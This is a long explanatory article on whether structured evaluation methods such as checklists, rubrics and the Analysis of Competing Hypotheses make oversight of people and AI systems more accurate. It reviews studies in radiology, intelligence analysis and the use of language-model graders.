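# Does structuring critiques and evaluations make oversight more accurate?

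## How could structure make a judgment more accurate, and how would one tell?

Structured evaluation means judging work by a set method instead of by unaided impression. The method may be a checklist, a scoring rubric, a matrix to fill in, or a rule that every comment must point to an exact passage. Intelligence agencies teach their analysts such methods, hospitals give radiologists report templates, and AI developers have both people and language models score answers against written criteria. These are all oversight in the broad sense of checking the output or conduct of an AI system or a person to accept, correct or reject it.

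Structure usually leaves a better record of how a judgment was reached, but it doesn't necessarily make the judgment more accurate. Organisations have often adopted structured methods without checking whether they improve accuracy. RAND studied how the US intelligence community uses structured analytic techniques, the step-by-step methods its analysts are told to use, and found that the community had made little effort to assess whether they improve analysis.

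### What "structure" covers

Suppose an AI system summarises a news article about a company's results, and a rater must decide whether the summary is fit to publish. The summary gives the annual loss as 40 million dollars instead of the article's 14 million, and it leaves out the chief executive's resignation.

In a free-form review, the rater reads both texts and notes whatever seems worth mentioning, perhaps that the summary is clear but one figure looks off. With a checklist, the rater answers fixed questions about whether every number matches the article, every name is spelled correctly, and the length is within the limit. A rater who really compares the numbers will catch the wrong figure but may miss the omitted resignation, because no question covers omissions. With span-level comments, the rater highlights "40 million" and writes the correct figure beside it, which a colleague can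 verify in seconds. The missing resignation is also hard to flag this way, because there is no passage to highlight.

These formats differ in more than layout, because "structure" can mean any of four interventions:

- A prescribed order of reasoning, such as listing every hypothesis before weighing the evidence. The matrix in the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, a technique for intelligence analysts, works this way.
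- A prescribed form for the output: headings, yes-or-no boxes, comments tied to passages. The evaluator can still reach the verdict in any way at all.
- A rule for combining part-judgments. The rater scores five criteria and a formula, not the rater, produces the total.
- Control over what the evaluator sees. An organiser may hide an earlier rater's score, or show the rater an AI-written critique and run the risk that the rater follows it when it is wrong.

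Practical advice tends to mix these together. Rickard's *Reducing Errors in Decision-Making* repeats a list from *Noise*, by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein. The list includes splitting a judgment into independent tasks, withholding information that could bias the judge, and averaging several people's views. An evaluator could do any of these without the others. A rubric usually includes both a form and a combining rule, so an experiment that compares "rubric" with "no rubric" cannot by itself show which one made the difference.

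### What studies measure

The most direct measure is accuracy against ground truth, the answer that counts as right, but it is also the hardest to get because somebody has to know that answer. Inter-rater agreement, how often different evaluators give the same judgment, can be measured without it. Collins compares this to checking a bathroom scale: a person who doesn't know their weight can't tell whether the scale reads too high, but can step on and off and see whether the reading changes. Not needing the right answer probably explains why so many studies of structure report only agreement.

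Other studies count the faults that evaluators find. That count means little without the number of false alarms, since a rater who highlights every sentence of a summary will catch any wrong figure in it. Some studies have experts grade the quality of the reasoning. RAND suggested a similar approach, with periodic reviews of whether the techniques help analysts meet official standards of analytic quality. This grading may be circular. If the standards reward considering alternatives and the technique requires analysts to list them, the grade goes up whether or not the conclusion is right. Gustafson, in *Structured intelligence analysis for the modern military*, accepts that gains in accuracy may be modest and defends the techniques mainly for making reasoning transparent and defensible. Gustafson adds that a traceable record lets reviewers give analysts feedback, which could improve accuracy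 later. That is plausible, but it depends on someone comparing the record with events.

Agreement and accuracy can rise together. In *Distributional Ratings, Judgment Decomposition, and Their Impact on Interrater Agreement* (1990), raters watched videotaped lectures and scored them on dimensions split more or less finely, and the finer split raised both. Studies more often report only one of the two. *Comparing holistic and disaggregated ratings in the evaluation of scientific presentations* (Arkes, Shaffer and Dawes, 2006) tested criterion-by-criterion scoring because the US National Institutes of Health had refused to use it for proposals until someone tested it on scientific material. Audience members at a convention gave each talk either one overall rating or five separate ones. The separate ratings were more reliable across raters in four of six sessions, significantly so in three. In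 a second experiment, with posters, the gain was not significant. Across both experiments, the variance of the separate ratings was smaller in 35 of 43 sessions. These results concern consistency and do not show whether the five-criterion raters were better at picking out the good talks.

Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, directly tested whether AI graders, language models that judge outputs, become more accurate when they agree more. They had five graders score news summaries against a rubric, found the clauses on which the graders disagreed most, and had one of the five rewrite only those clauses. Agreement rose by 0.069 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The rank correlation with expert ratings showed no clear change (−0.007, 95% interval −0.037 to 0.021). Rewriting the same number of less contested clauses barely changed agreement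 and, if anything, brought the graders slightly closer to the experts. On two other datasets, of medical conversations and of chat, the targeted rewriting did not meet the preset criteria for either agreement or match with experts. On the news summaries, it seems to have made the graders interpret the rubric more similarly without bringing their interpretation closer to the experts'.

Song, Zheng and Xu (2026), in *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus*, give a case where agreement fell as graders noticed more. Two AI graders gave 9.9 and 9.3 out of 10 to a pitch for a for-profit school-tutoring company in China, a type of business that China had banned in 2021. The researchers then made the graders write down what they knew about the field before scoring. The grader that had given 9.3 dropped to 6.5, the other stayed at 9.9, and a third gave 3.7. In the same experiments, scores from graders who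 each wrote their own rubric had a correlation of about 0.24. When the graders shared five headings, such as "content" and "style", but still wrote their own criteria, the correlation was about 0.62. Song and colleagues conclude that the shared structure accounts for some 62% of the agreement. Part of that is unsurprising, since graders who score different qualities have little reason to agree. The study also had no human ground truth, so it can show that agreement is fragile but not which scores were right.

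Even "ground truth" is often the vote of a few more raters, and this can change which system appears better. *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (2021) compares two classifiers on items whose true labels are known. The second classifier is slightly better when scored against the true labels, but the first is better when scored against a panel of three human raters.

### Measuring the error

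For scores on a scale, a common measure is the mean absolute error, the average distance between a judged number and the correct one:

mean absolute error = (|judged₁ − true₁| + … + |judgedₙ − trueₙ|) / n

If a rater gives 60, 75 and 75 to three answers that deserve 70, 70 and 90, the distances are 10, 5 and 15, and the mean absolute error is 10.

For probabilities the usual measure is the Brier score, the squared error of the forecast, averaged when there are several:

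Brier score = ((p₁ − o₁)² + … + (pₙ − oₙ)²) / n

Here p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the claim turned out to be true and 0 if not. A rater who is 80% sure that an answer is correct scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if it is, and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it isn't. Lower scores are better. A rater who always says 50% scores 0.25 without knowing anything, so 0.25 is a useful benchmark.

Squaring has a useful consequence. The mean squared error of a set of judgments splits exactly into two parts:

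mean squared error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the average judgment lies from the truth, and variance is how widely judgments scatter around their average. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein call this scatter noise. In *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, they compare judgments to the shots of teams at a shooting range, where one team's shots may land in a tight cluster off to one side and another's all over the target. In Behavioral Scientist's *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*, Kahneman said he suspected that noise does more damage than bias in many situations.

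Take an answer whose true score is 70, with four free-form raters and four who use a checklist.

| | Free-form | Checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 55, 65, 75, 85 | 58, 60, 60, 62 |
| Average rating | 70 | 60 |
| Bias² | 0 | 100 |
| Variance | 125 | 2 |
| Mean squared error of a single rating | 125 | 102 |
| Mean absolute error of a single rating | 10 | 10 |
| Squared error of the panel's average | 0 | 100 |

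The checklist raters agree with each other far more than the other group does. A single checklist rating is also more accurate by squared error, though the two groups tie on mean absolute error. But the panel's average goes from exactly right to ten points wrong with the checklist, and a study that reported only agreement would make the checklist look like a clear success.

The free-form average is exactly right here by construction, so a fairer comparison uses the expected error of new raters from the same two pools. If their errors are independent, the expected squared error of an average of n ratings is bias² + variance/n. This is 125 for one free-form rater and 102 for one checklist rater. With two raters, it is 62.5 for free-form and 101 for the checklist, and with four it is about 31 and 100.5. So in this example the checklist is more accurate only when each item has a single rater.

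If the organisation has some items with known answers, it can measure the checklist's ten-point shortfall and add it back, which makes the checklist raters the most accurate, with a squared error of 2. If it only needs to rank answers, a constant shortfall doesn't change the order. Both cases depend on the shortfall being the same for every item. It won't be the same if the checklist omits some merit, because the checklist will then underrate only the answers that have that merit.

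Forecasting research adds a third component, information, which is how much judgments respond to evidence that bears on the outcome. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021) built a statistical model that separates bias, information and noise, and applied it to the Good Judgment Project, a multi-year geopolitical forecasting tournament. INSEAD slides (2023) on that analysis list noise reduction as a key driver of accuracy. *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, by Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, reports that simple averaging works almost entirely by reducing noise. If a checklist only reduces noise, then asking several people and averaging their judgments is a very easy alternative.

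Averaging works better when raters make different mistakes. If the errors of any two of n raters correlate at r, the panel carries about as much information as n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent raters. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured an average correlation of 0.21 among ten AI graders, which makes them worth roughly 3.5 independent ones. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found a correlation of 0.39, which makes its nine graders worth about 2.2. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such item in the whole set. Neither result is about structure, but giving every rater the same list could also lead them to miss the same problems.

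### Why structure might help, and why it might hurt

The simplest reason to expect structure to help is that people forget to check things. *Reporting frequency of radiology findings increases after introducing visual rating scales* describes a department that gave its radiologists a template for brain scans of patients with memory problems. The share of reports mentioning shrinkage in one region listed on the template rose from 29% to 76%, and the share of true cases that the reports caught rose from 10% to 55%. The before and after reports were for different patients, so other changes may have contributed. A prompt also doesn't guarantee that people will check. In *Structured Reporting in Neuroradiology*, an expert filling in a form for brain tumours covered far more items than free-style reports did, but left out an aneurysm, a small stroke and a second tumour, even though the form included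 questions about vessels, strokes and tumours.

Structure might also reduce noise, by giving raters the same questions and the same scale. If that were all it did, ratings would cluster, single judgments would improve and panel averages would hardly change. Structure may also help raters apply the criteria evenly. Arkes, González-Vallejo and colleagues (2010), in *Assessing the merits and faults of holistic and disaggregated judgments*, had people evaluate colleges and job applicants, either with one overall (holistic) judgment or by rating each attribute separately. In the two college studies, totals computed from the separate ratings followed the attributes more closely than the holistic ratings did. The totals also matched people's own head-to-head choices better when they judged ten colleges, but not when they judged sixty. Participants still preferred the holistic method. One explanation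 the researchers tested is that an overall score lets people include considerations that appeal to them but should not count.

However, a list may also narrow reviewers' attention to the items on it. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes an experiment with a fault tree, a diagram of the ways something can go wrong, which here showed why a car might fail to start. People who saw the full tree put 7.8% of failures under "all other problems". A second group saw a tree without the branches for the starting system, the ignition and mischief, so their "other" category should have risen sixfold, to 46.8%, but it only doubled. Car mechanics with about 15 years' experience were almost as insensitive to the missing branches. In a follow-up, people who saw a shortened tree also thought the car was less likely to fail to start at all. A short list of possible faults might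 likewise make an output look safer to an overseer than it is.

The layout of a list affects people's judgments, as do its omissions. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein found in *Fault Trees* that people thought a branch was more important when it was presented as two. *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* returned to the omissions in 1994. Its results suggested that relying on what comes readily to mind can distort such estimates broadly, and that ambiguity about which causes belong where makes the problem worse.

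Even when a rater judges every part correctly, a bad rule for combining those judgments can make the total misleading. Suppose a rater scores medical advice with ten equally weighted yes-or-no questions, one of which is whether the dose is right. Advice with a lethal dose and no other fault would score 90%, but someone judging the advice as a whole would reject it.

Filling in a form may also take effort away from the judgment itself. In *Cohort study of structured reporting compared with conventional dictation*, Johnson, Chen and colleagues had radiology residents report the same 25 brain scans twice, four months apart. Residents who dictated freely both times improved slightly, from 91.4 to 92.4 for accuracy and from 67.8 to 71.7 for completeness. Those who switched to a structured reporting system fell from 91.5 to 88.7 for accuracy and from 68.7 to 54.3 for completeness. The drop in completeness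 is striking because a form should help people avoid omissions. The residents who switched complained most often that the system constrained what they could report and took too long.

*The influence of structured reporting*, a study of head and neck ultrasound, found the opposite. Structured reports were 77.3% accurate and 72.4% complete, while free-text reports were 12.5% accurate and 20.5% complete. The low free-text accuracy probably reflects omitted details more than wrong diagnoses, so the two experiments may not have measured the same kind of accuracy.

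## Does the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses make intelligence analysts more accurate?

The Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) is one of the techniques intelligence agencies teach most widely. Richards Heuer, a CIA analyst, devised it to counter confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports a favoured explanation and discount other evidence. His *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999) collects articles he wrote for internal CIA use between 1978 and 1986. In its chapter on ACH, he called the technique "a surprisingly effective, proven process".

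Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts’ judgment accuracy*, trace the spread of ACH to the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Until then, structured techniques had been largely optional. Both events raised the question of why intelligence agencies had been so wrong, and in 2004 a US reform law made such techniques mandatory. The UK and other Western countries made similar changes. In a 2009 handbook, the US government called ACH "highly effective" when there is a lot of data to absorb, but cited no evidence.

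### The eight steps and the scoring rule

Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*, set out the eight steps as UK analysts learned them:

1. Identify all possible hypotheses, which should be mutually exclusive.
2. List the relevant evidence, including assumptions and the absence of things one would expect to see if a hypothesis were true.
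3. Draw a matrix with the hypotheses across the top and the evidence down the side. Working row by row, rate each item as consistent or inconsistent with each hypothesis, or as not applicable. Especially compelling items get a double mark.
4. Delete evidence that doesn't help to tell the hypotheses apart, reconsider the hypotheses, and redraw the matrix.
5. Add up the inconsistent ratings for each hypothesis. The one with the lowest total is tentatively the most likely.
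6. Check whether the conclusion would change if a few critical items were wrong or misleading.
7. Report the relative likelihood of all the hypotheses, and why the alternatives lost.
8. List future events that would support or undermine the conclusion.

Most of these steps remind analysts to do things that a careful person might do anyway. Step 5 is different because it sets the rule for combining the ratings, which determines the answer. In its numerical form, analysts rate how well each item of evidence fits each hypothesis, from −2 (highly inconsistent) to 2 (highly consistent), and then add up only the negative ratings. Mandel and colleagues give an example with five items of evidence, in which hypothesis A is rated {2, 2, 2, 2, −2} and hypothesis B is rated {0, 0, 1, 0, −1}. A scores −2 and B scores −1, so B wins under ACH, although four of the five items fit A very well and almost nothing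 points to B. If all the ratings counted, A would win by 6 to 0.

The idea behind the rule is sensible. Evidence that fits one hypothesis often fits its rivals just as well, so a long list of supporting items can mean very little. But the remedy is to compare the ratings within each row, and in this example four of the rows favour A. Mandel and colleagues suspect that the rule comes from misapplying the philosopher Karl Popper's argument that universal claims can be refuted but never proved. One black swan refutes "all swans are white", but the claim that a particular country is building a nuclear weapon is not universal, and a single contrary item will rarely settle it.

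The result also depends on how readily an analyst uses −2, the stronger negative rating. Suppose three analysts agree that five items are mildly inconsistent with A and that three items are more seriously inconsistent with B. All three analysts score A at −5. The first rates each of the three items against B as −2, scores B at −6 and favours A. The second rates each of them as −1, scores B at −3 and favours B. The third gives two ratings of −2 and one of −1, so A and B tie.

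Finally, ACH has no step for considering base rates, meaning how common each possibility is before any evidence comes in. This omission mattered a great deal in the main experiment on the technique.

### An experiment with 50 analysts

Mandel and colleagues recruited 50 analysts attending a course at a UK intelligence organisation. On average, they were 28 years old and had 14 months' experience. The researchers randomly assigned half of them to learn ACH and then use it on a test problem. The other half did the problem before their ACH training and could use any approach they liked.

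The control group was instructed to give the relative likelihood of all the hypotheses, the most diagnostic evidence, and the reasons for rejecting the alternatives. The ACH group had to give almost the same information at step 7 of its answer sheet. So the experiment mainly tests the matrix and the scoring rule. It provides little evidence about the general advice to consider alternatives, since both groups received that advice.

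The analysts had to judge which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to. They knew each tribe's share of the population. They also knew how common 12 features were in each tribe, such as being under 40 or speaking a certain language, and which of these features the man had. The scenario included a truth serum, so they could take his answers as accurate.

Bayes' theorem gives the correct answer. For each tribe, one multiplies its share of the population by the chance that a member would have exactly this man's combination of features, and then divides by the total for all four tribes. If the features are independent of each other within a tribe, that chance is the product of 12 numbers. (For a feature that the man lacks, the number is one minus its frequency in the tribe.) For the Conda tribe it is

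0.90 × 0.25 × 0.50 × 0.10 × 0.90 × 0.25 × 0.50 × 0.10 × 0.75 × 0.25 × 0.60 × 0.60 ≈ 0.00000854

or 8.54 in a million. The same calculation for all four tribes gives:

| Tribe | Share of population | Chance of these features (per million) | Share × chance | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acanda | 5% | 9.27 | 0.46 | 8% |
| Bango | 20% | 4.12 | 0.82 | 15% |
| Conda | 30% | 8.54 | 2.56 | 46% |
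| Dengo | 45% | 3.80 | 1.71 | 31% |

Conda is the most likely tribe. Acanda matches the features best, but it is the least likely of the four because so few people belong to it. An analyst who weighed all 12 features perfectly but forgot the population shares would therefore choose Acanda.

After working through the problem, every analyst gave a probability for each tribe and rated how useful each feature had been. The researchers compared these ratings with each feature's true value, which they defined as how much knowing the feature improves the chance of naming the right tribe.

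| | ACH | Control | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute error of the four probabilities | .26 | .21 | .14 |
| Sum of the four probabilities (should be 1) | 1.77 | 1.54 | .13 |
| Rank correlation with the correct probabilities | .29 | .24 | .78 |
| Correlation of usefulness ratings with true value | .68 | .17 | < .001 |

The control group was a little more accurate, but a gap of this size could easily arise by chance. The 95% interval for the difference runs from .02 in favour of ACH to .11 against it, so a large benefit is unlikely on this task, but the effect could be anything from a slight benefit to a considerable harm. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of the observed size, the experiment would have needed about 85 analysts in each group instead of 25.

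Both groups did badly. The analysts did better than random numbers between 0 and 1, which would have produced an average error of .33. But someone who ignored all the information and gave each tribe 25% would have had an error of only .13, and someone who repeated the population shares would have had an error of .10.

One reason is that the analysts' probabilities added up to far more than 1. When the researchers asked only whether the man was from a friendly or a hostile tribe, the two answers added up to about 1 in both groups. The totals exceeded 1 when the researchers split the same possibilities into four, much as in the fault-tree experiments by Fischhoff and colleagues.

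### Better at weighing evidence, but not at judging

ACH's only clear advantage was a very large one in the usefulness ratings. Oddly, the ACH analysts were no better at using the evidence, even though they knew much better which of it mattered.

Mandel and colleagues offer a tentative explanation. ACH analysts fill in the matrix row by row, comparing how one piece of evidence bears on every hypothesis, which is good practice for judging how useful it is. To judge a hypothesis, they have to combine all the evidence in its column, and ACH's only method for doing so is to sum the negative ratings, which reduces each item to 0, −1 or −2. The base rates probably explain some of the result too, since on this problem an analyst who understood the features perfectly but ignored the base rates would choose the wrong tribe.

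Mandel and colleagues also found that analysts in the control group who gave better usefulness ratings made smaller errors (a correlation of −.42), whereas in the ACH group the two were almost unrelated (−.10). They take this to suggest that ACH disconnects how analysts evaluate evidence from how they evaluate hypotheses. It may, but with 25 people in each group the two correlations are not reliably different, and the researchers themselves want to see the finding repeated.

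### Correcting and averaging the answers

The same experiment tested two statistical corrections that don't require analysts to change how they work. The first makes each analyst's probabilities coherent by replacing them with the closest set of numbers that adds up to 1. If an analyst gives .2, .3, .4 and .3, which total 1.2, the method subtracts .05 from each to get .15, .25, .35 and .25. This cut the mean absolute error for all 50 analysts from .23 to .15. It also left almost no difference between the groups (.01), which suggests that ACH had mostly inflated the totals and had not made analysts worse at telling the tribes apart. The simpler method of dividing each number by the total worked slightly better, reducing the error to .13.

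The second repair was to average the corrected answers. With all 50 analysts, the error fell to .09, 61% below where it started. Most of the gain came from averaging just three people. Giving extra weight to the more coherent analysts did no better than a simple average.

Averaging random answers reduced the error by a similar amount, because it pulls every tribe's estimate towards 25%, which is already a fairly good answer to this problem. The ranking of the tribes is more informative, because averaging more analysts steadily improved it and averaging random answers did not. The group therefore had some real knowledge that individuals lacked. Still, the best result, .09, is hardly better than the .10 from copying the population shares.

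All the accuracy results also call for caution because the "correct" probabilities assume that the 12 features are independent within each tribe, which the scenario doesn't state. If large families and religious practice tend to go together among the Conda, for example, the right answer changes and so does every analyst's error. The researchers found no sign that the analysts had thought about such connections, but the whole comparison still relies on one set of four numbers from one invented case.

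### What the analysts did with the technique

Dhami and colleagues examined the written work of the same 50 analysts. Their paper therefore reanalyzes one experiment and is not an independent replication, though people sometimes cite the two papers as separate evidence against ACH. It does show how the analysts reached their answers. Some of the control group's notes were too sparse to score, so the totals vary.

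| | ACH | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Identified all 12 items of evidence | 23 of 25 | 17 of 25 |
| Considered how diagnostic the evidence was | 20 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| Tested how sensitive the conclusion was | 15 of 25 | 1 of 25 |
| Used the population shares | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Reached a conclusion that matched their own working | 16 of 25 | 16 of 16 |
| Ranked two or more tribes as equally likely | 20 of 25 | 3 of 16 |
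| Chose the correct tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |

ACH made analysts more thorough in the steps it includes but less likely to use the population shares, which are important but not part of the method. Half of the control group used them without prompting, compared with almost nobody in the ACH group. Any checklist might narrow attention in this way, and here it happened to professionals who had the relevant percentages printed in front of them.

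Most of the ACH group also didn't follow the scoring rule. Only five of the 25 counted just the inconsistent evidence, as their training required, and 19 added up the consistent evidence as well. Sixteen of the control analysts drew a matrix without being told to, so the two groups' methods differed less than their instructions did. Departures from Heuer's method aren't limited to these trainees. Dhami and colleagues point out that the UK Ministry of Defence's own handbook tells analysts to score how likely the evidence would be under each hypothesis and add up the scores, which is closer to counting support than to Heuer's rule. They also cite a 2007 study in which army intelligence officers resisted using ACH even after training and repeated instructions.

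Applying ACH's rule faithfully would not have helped here, which answers the possible objection that the experiment tested a half-applied version of ACH. Suppose an analyst rates a feature as highly inconsistent with a tribe (−2) if the chance of seeing it there is 10%, as inconsistent (−1) if the chance is 25%, and gives no penalty if it is 40% or more. All four tribes then score −7. If the analyst also counts the 40% cases as inconsistent, Dengo drops to −9 and comes last, although it is the second most likely tribe. Given such a coarse rule, it is not surprising that 20 of the 25 ACH analysts ended up with ties.

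### Other experiments

The earlier studies were too small to settle much. Lehner and colleagues (2008) tested 24 people. According to Dhami and colleagues' summary, ACH reduced confirmation bias in those without analytic experience but not in those with it, partly because the experienced group was less biased to begin with. Another 2008 study had nine teams of three students, all of whom used ACH, so it had no comparison group. Two papers on a group of 27 junior engineers found no consistent advantage for ACH over two other techniques in how many hypotheses people came up with or how often the evidence supported their choice.

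Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, responded to the complaint that real evidence isn't given in exact percentages. They had 227 Canadian graduates decide, in six cases, whether a graffiti suspect was a gang member or a street artist. Each case had a background check, worded as "likely" or "highly likely", and two informants whose reliability was graded on NATO's letter-and-number scale. Before seeing the cases, participants said what probability each of these terms meant to them. The researchers could then work out what each person should conclude from their own interpretation of the evidence.

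This design measures coherence, meaning whether a person's judgments fit together, not whether they are right. ACH did not improve coherence on any measure. With or without ACH, people's probabilities for the two hypotheses added up to more than 1, and people adjusted them much too little in response to the evidence. The cases came in pairs that were identical except for swapped labels, so a consistent person should have given mirror-image answers. The average discrepancy from this pattern was .22 with ACH and .18 without (p = .051), so if ACH affected consistency at all, it probably reduced it slightly.

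In the ACH group, evidence that participants considered no better than a coin toss still shifted the scores about 30% as much as evidence they considered certain. Several worthless informants could therefore cancel out an excellent one. The researchers didn't collect these ratings from the control group, which may have made the same mistake. The participants were also laypeople with a very short introduction to the technique, so the study is weak evidence about trained analysts.

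Karvetski and Mandel describe two other experiments. In one, by Karvetski, Mandel and Irwin (2020), people playing the role of analysts gave probabilities before and after using ACH. After ACH, their answers were less coherent and group averages were less accurate. Participants also tended to count two perfectly correlated clues as separate evidence. In the other, Whitesmith (2019) found that ACH reduced neither confirmation bias nor the influence of the order in which evidence arrived. Maegherman and colleagues (2020) got a similar result with 191 law students who judged a suspect's guilt. The ACH group and a group that had only read about cognitive bias gave similar ratings of guilt, and only about a third of the ACH group reported using the matrix.

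Two later experiments tested assumptions behind ACH, not the whole procedure. In the first, 161 staff and students at a UK university compared two hypotheses using 12 items of evidence already marked as consistent or inconsistent. Those who saw the hypotheses as rows were less likely to rely only on supporting evidence than those who saw them as columns, as in Heuer's layout, or read plain text. In the second, 62 Dutch analysts and officer cadets worked on similar problems without ACH training. About two thirds balanced the evidence for and against, and only 19% relied on supporting evidence alone. Almost all of those who balanced the evidence also changed their answer when the credibility of the evidence changed, but only a third of those who counted just the inconsistent evidence did. The problems were designed to reveal people's strategies and had no true answer. Still, the results suggest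 that relying on supporting evidence alone is less common among analysts than Heuer supposed, and that counting only inconsistent evidence, as he advised, can lead people to neglect how credible it is.

### The case for ACH

In a 2017 review of analytic techniques, however, Coulthart concluded that ACH was effective and had "a highly credible evidence base". Mandel and colleagues call this conclusion unwarranted because the studies available at the time were small, often lacked a proper control group, and almost never measured accuracy. Their criticism seems right, at least about accuracy.

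Another defence of ACH is that it is meant to rank hypotheses, so testing it on probabilities is unfair. Mandel and colleagues checked the rankings and found that they correlated poorly with the correct answer both with ACH (.29) and without it (.24). Only one of the 25 ACH analysts put the four tribes in the right order, compared with two of the 16 control analysts who gave a full ranking. Judged on rankings, ACH doesn't seem to do harm, since most of its disadvantage came from inflated totals that don't affect a ranking, but it shows no benefit either.

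The claim that ACH makes reasoning more transparent is more plausible. The ACH analysts listed more of the evidence, and a reviewer could see how they had judged each item. But a record is only useful for checking reasoning if it shows how the analyst reached the conclusion, and nine of the 25 ACH analysts reached a conclusion that didn't match their own matrix. Only one applied the rating scale consistently from item to item. A supervisor who noticed a mismatch between matrix and conclusion could ask about it, which is an advantage over having no record. These experiments had nobody in that role, so they can't show whether asking would lead to better answers.

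Perhaps the best argument for ACH is that the experiments left out the problems it was designed for. Real analysts have to think of the hypotheses themselves and keep track of far more than 12 facts. In the tribe problem, the scenario named all four hypotheses and nearly everyone in both groups considered them all, so step 1 could not help. Mandel and colleagues reply that they see no reason why a method that fails on a tidy problem should succeed on a messy one. Their reply is fair about the scoring rule, which would be just as crude with better hypotheses, but it is less convincing about the first two steps, which may be useful mainly in messy cases. Karvetski and Mandel themselves suggest that ACH might help the weakest analysts while distracting the best ones, but nobody has yet tested this on people.

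### ACH run by language models

Several groups have recently used language models to fill in the matrix. *GroundWork* (2026) presents a tool in which a model finds evidence and marks how each item bears on two opposing judgments. In one demonstration, about dependence on China for magnets, most of the evidence described conditions common to both judgments, so it couldn't help an analyst choose between them. This is useful for an analyst to know, but the demonstration didn't measure whether the tool makes analysts more accurate.

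Aperstein, Remez and Apartsin have designed a more direct test in *Evidence Matrix Reasoning*, using forecasting questions with known outcomes. Their version counts evidence for a hypothesis as well as against it, unlike Heuer's, and gives more weight to evidence that fits some hypotheses better than others. They plan to compare it with eight other ways of prompting a model, all using the same articles, but have not yet reported the full results.

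Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) did measure accuracy in *AgentCDM*. They trained a small model to answer multiple-choice questions by choosing between answers that other models had proposed. The model was given the full ACH procedure at first, then gradually less of it. After training, it was more accurate than majority voting, models given the ACH instructions without the training, and a judge with no set method. On one difficult test, it scored 22.5 and 29.3 percentage points higher than two of the older models did alone. However, the training rewarded correct answers as well as adherence to ACH, so comparing it with untrained models can't show how much of the gain came from ACH.

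The broadest test so far, *Before the Action* (Zhong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), gave 15 models 988 cases, from accident investigations to company accounts, and asked for hypotheses worth pursuing. Each model did this once directly and once with a library of 12 structured techniques to choose from, including ACH. An AI grader compared the results, and its rankings closely matched those of human experts. The techniques' effect on a model's rating ranged from a gain of 88 points to a loss of nearly 60, on a scale where the best and worst models were about 360 points apart. These ratings reflect how good the hypotheses looked, not whether they were true, and the test doesn't separate ACH's effect from that of the other techniques. Across all 15 models, initial strength had almost no relationship to gain (a correlation of −0.10), although the two extremes fit Karvetski and Mandel's suggestion.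 The model that gained most had been the weakest without the techniques, and the one that lost most had been the second strongest.

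## Do looser structured methods improve analysts' reasoning?

ACH prescribes the order of an analyst's work and the rule for turning ratings into an answer. A looser method could keep the useful reminders, such as looking for alternative explanations, and leave the rest to the analyst. From 2017 to 2020, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies, paid for a large attempt to develop such methods. The programme was called CREATE (Crowdsourcing Evidence, Argumentation, Thinking and Evaluation).

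### The CREATE programme

CREATE funded teams at four universities (Melbourne, Monash, George Mason and Syracuse) to build online platforms where groups could reason through a problem. The University of Melbourne's *Making big sense of big data* put IARPA's funding for this research at over US$100 million. According to Wright's *Intelligence analysis in multidisciplinary teams* (2020), each platform had to include at least one structured technique and produce reports that graders could score for quality. Crowdsourcing, in which many people contribute to one piece of work, was optional at first and compulsory later. The teams also had to show that their platforms clearly beat ordinary collaborative tools such as Google Docs.

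IARPA planned three phases over four and a half years. Only Melbourne's platform, SWARM, reached the second phase, and the programme ended before the third. IARPA's programme page, *CREATE*, cites as an example of the programme's value a report on relaxing COVID-19 restrictions that about 100 Australian researchers wrote on SWARM in three weeks in 2020. This shows that a large group can finish a report quickly on the platform, but not that the report was better than one written another way. Two experiments provide better evidence.

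### A flexible technique against an ordered one

*Flexible versus structured support for reasoning* (Stromer-Galley, Rossini and colleagues, 2021) compared three ways of working on an intelligence problem in a web application. One group reasoned unaided, another followed a conventional technique with a set sequence of steps, and the third used TRACE, the Syracuse team's application, which supports reasoning without imposing a sequence. Before building TRACE, the team asked nine current and former analysts to talk through how they would work out a foreign leader's motives.

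The researchers recruited US residents with at least a bachelor's degree, not analysts, through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks. Coders scored the participants' written answers with a codebook and a key for each problem. TRACE users reasoned better than people in the other two conditions. Stromer-Galley and colleagues suggest that training should support flexible processes more than fixed sequences.

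The result counts against the idea that more prescriptive methods are always better. It is weaker evidence that freedom itself caused the improvement, because the two techniques probably also differed in what they prompted people to think about. In 40 cases, a setup error let people in a control condition write comments on the source documents. If this had any effect, it probably helped the control group, so it is unlikely to explain TRACE's advantage.

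In a 2009 lecture, Heuer defended grading reasoning instead of accuracy. He argued that accuracy is a poor test of a technique because circumstances change after the analyst writes, and because it is hard to call a single probability right or wrong. That is a fair point about any one judgment, but experimenters can use the Brier score to measure the accuracy of probabilities over many judgments. They can also use problems with known answers, as several of the ACH studies did.

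### Groups that write rival reports

The Melbourne team's technique, Contending Analyses, is looser than most. Members of a group draft several reports on the same problem, using any method they like, including ACH. They comment on each other's drafts, rate them, and develop the best one into the group's answer. SWARM gives users anonymous names so they can criticise freely, and offers a library of optional analytic techniques.

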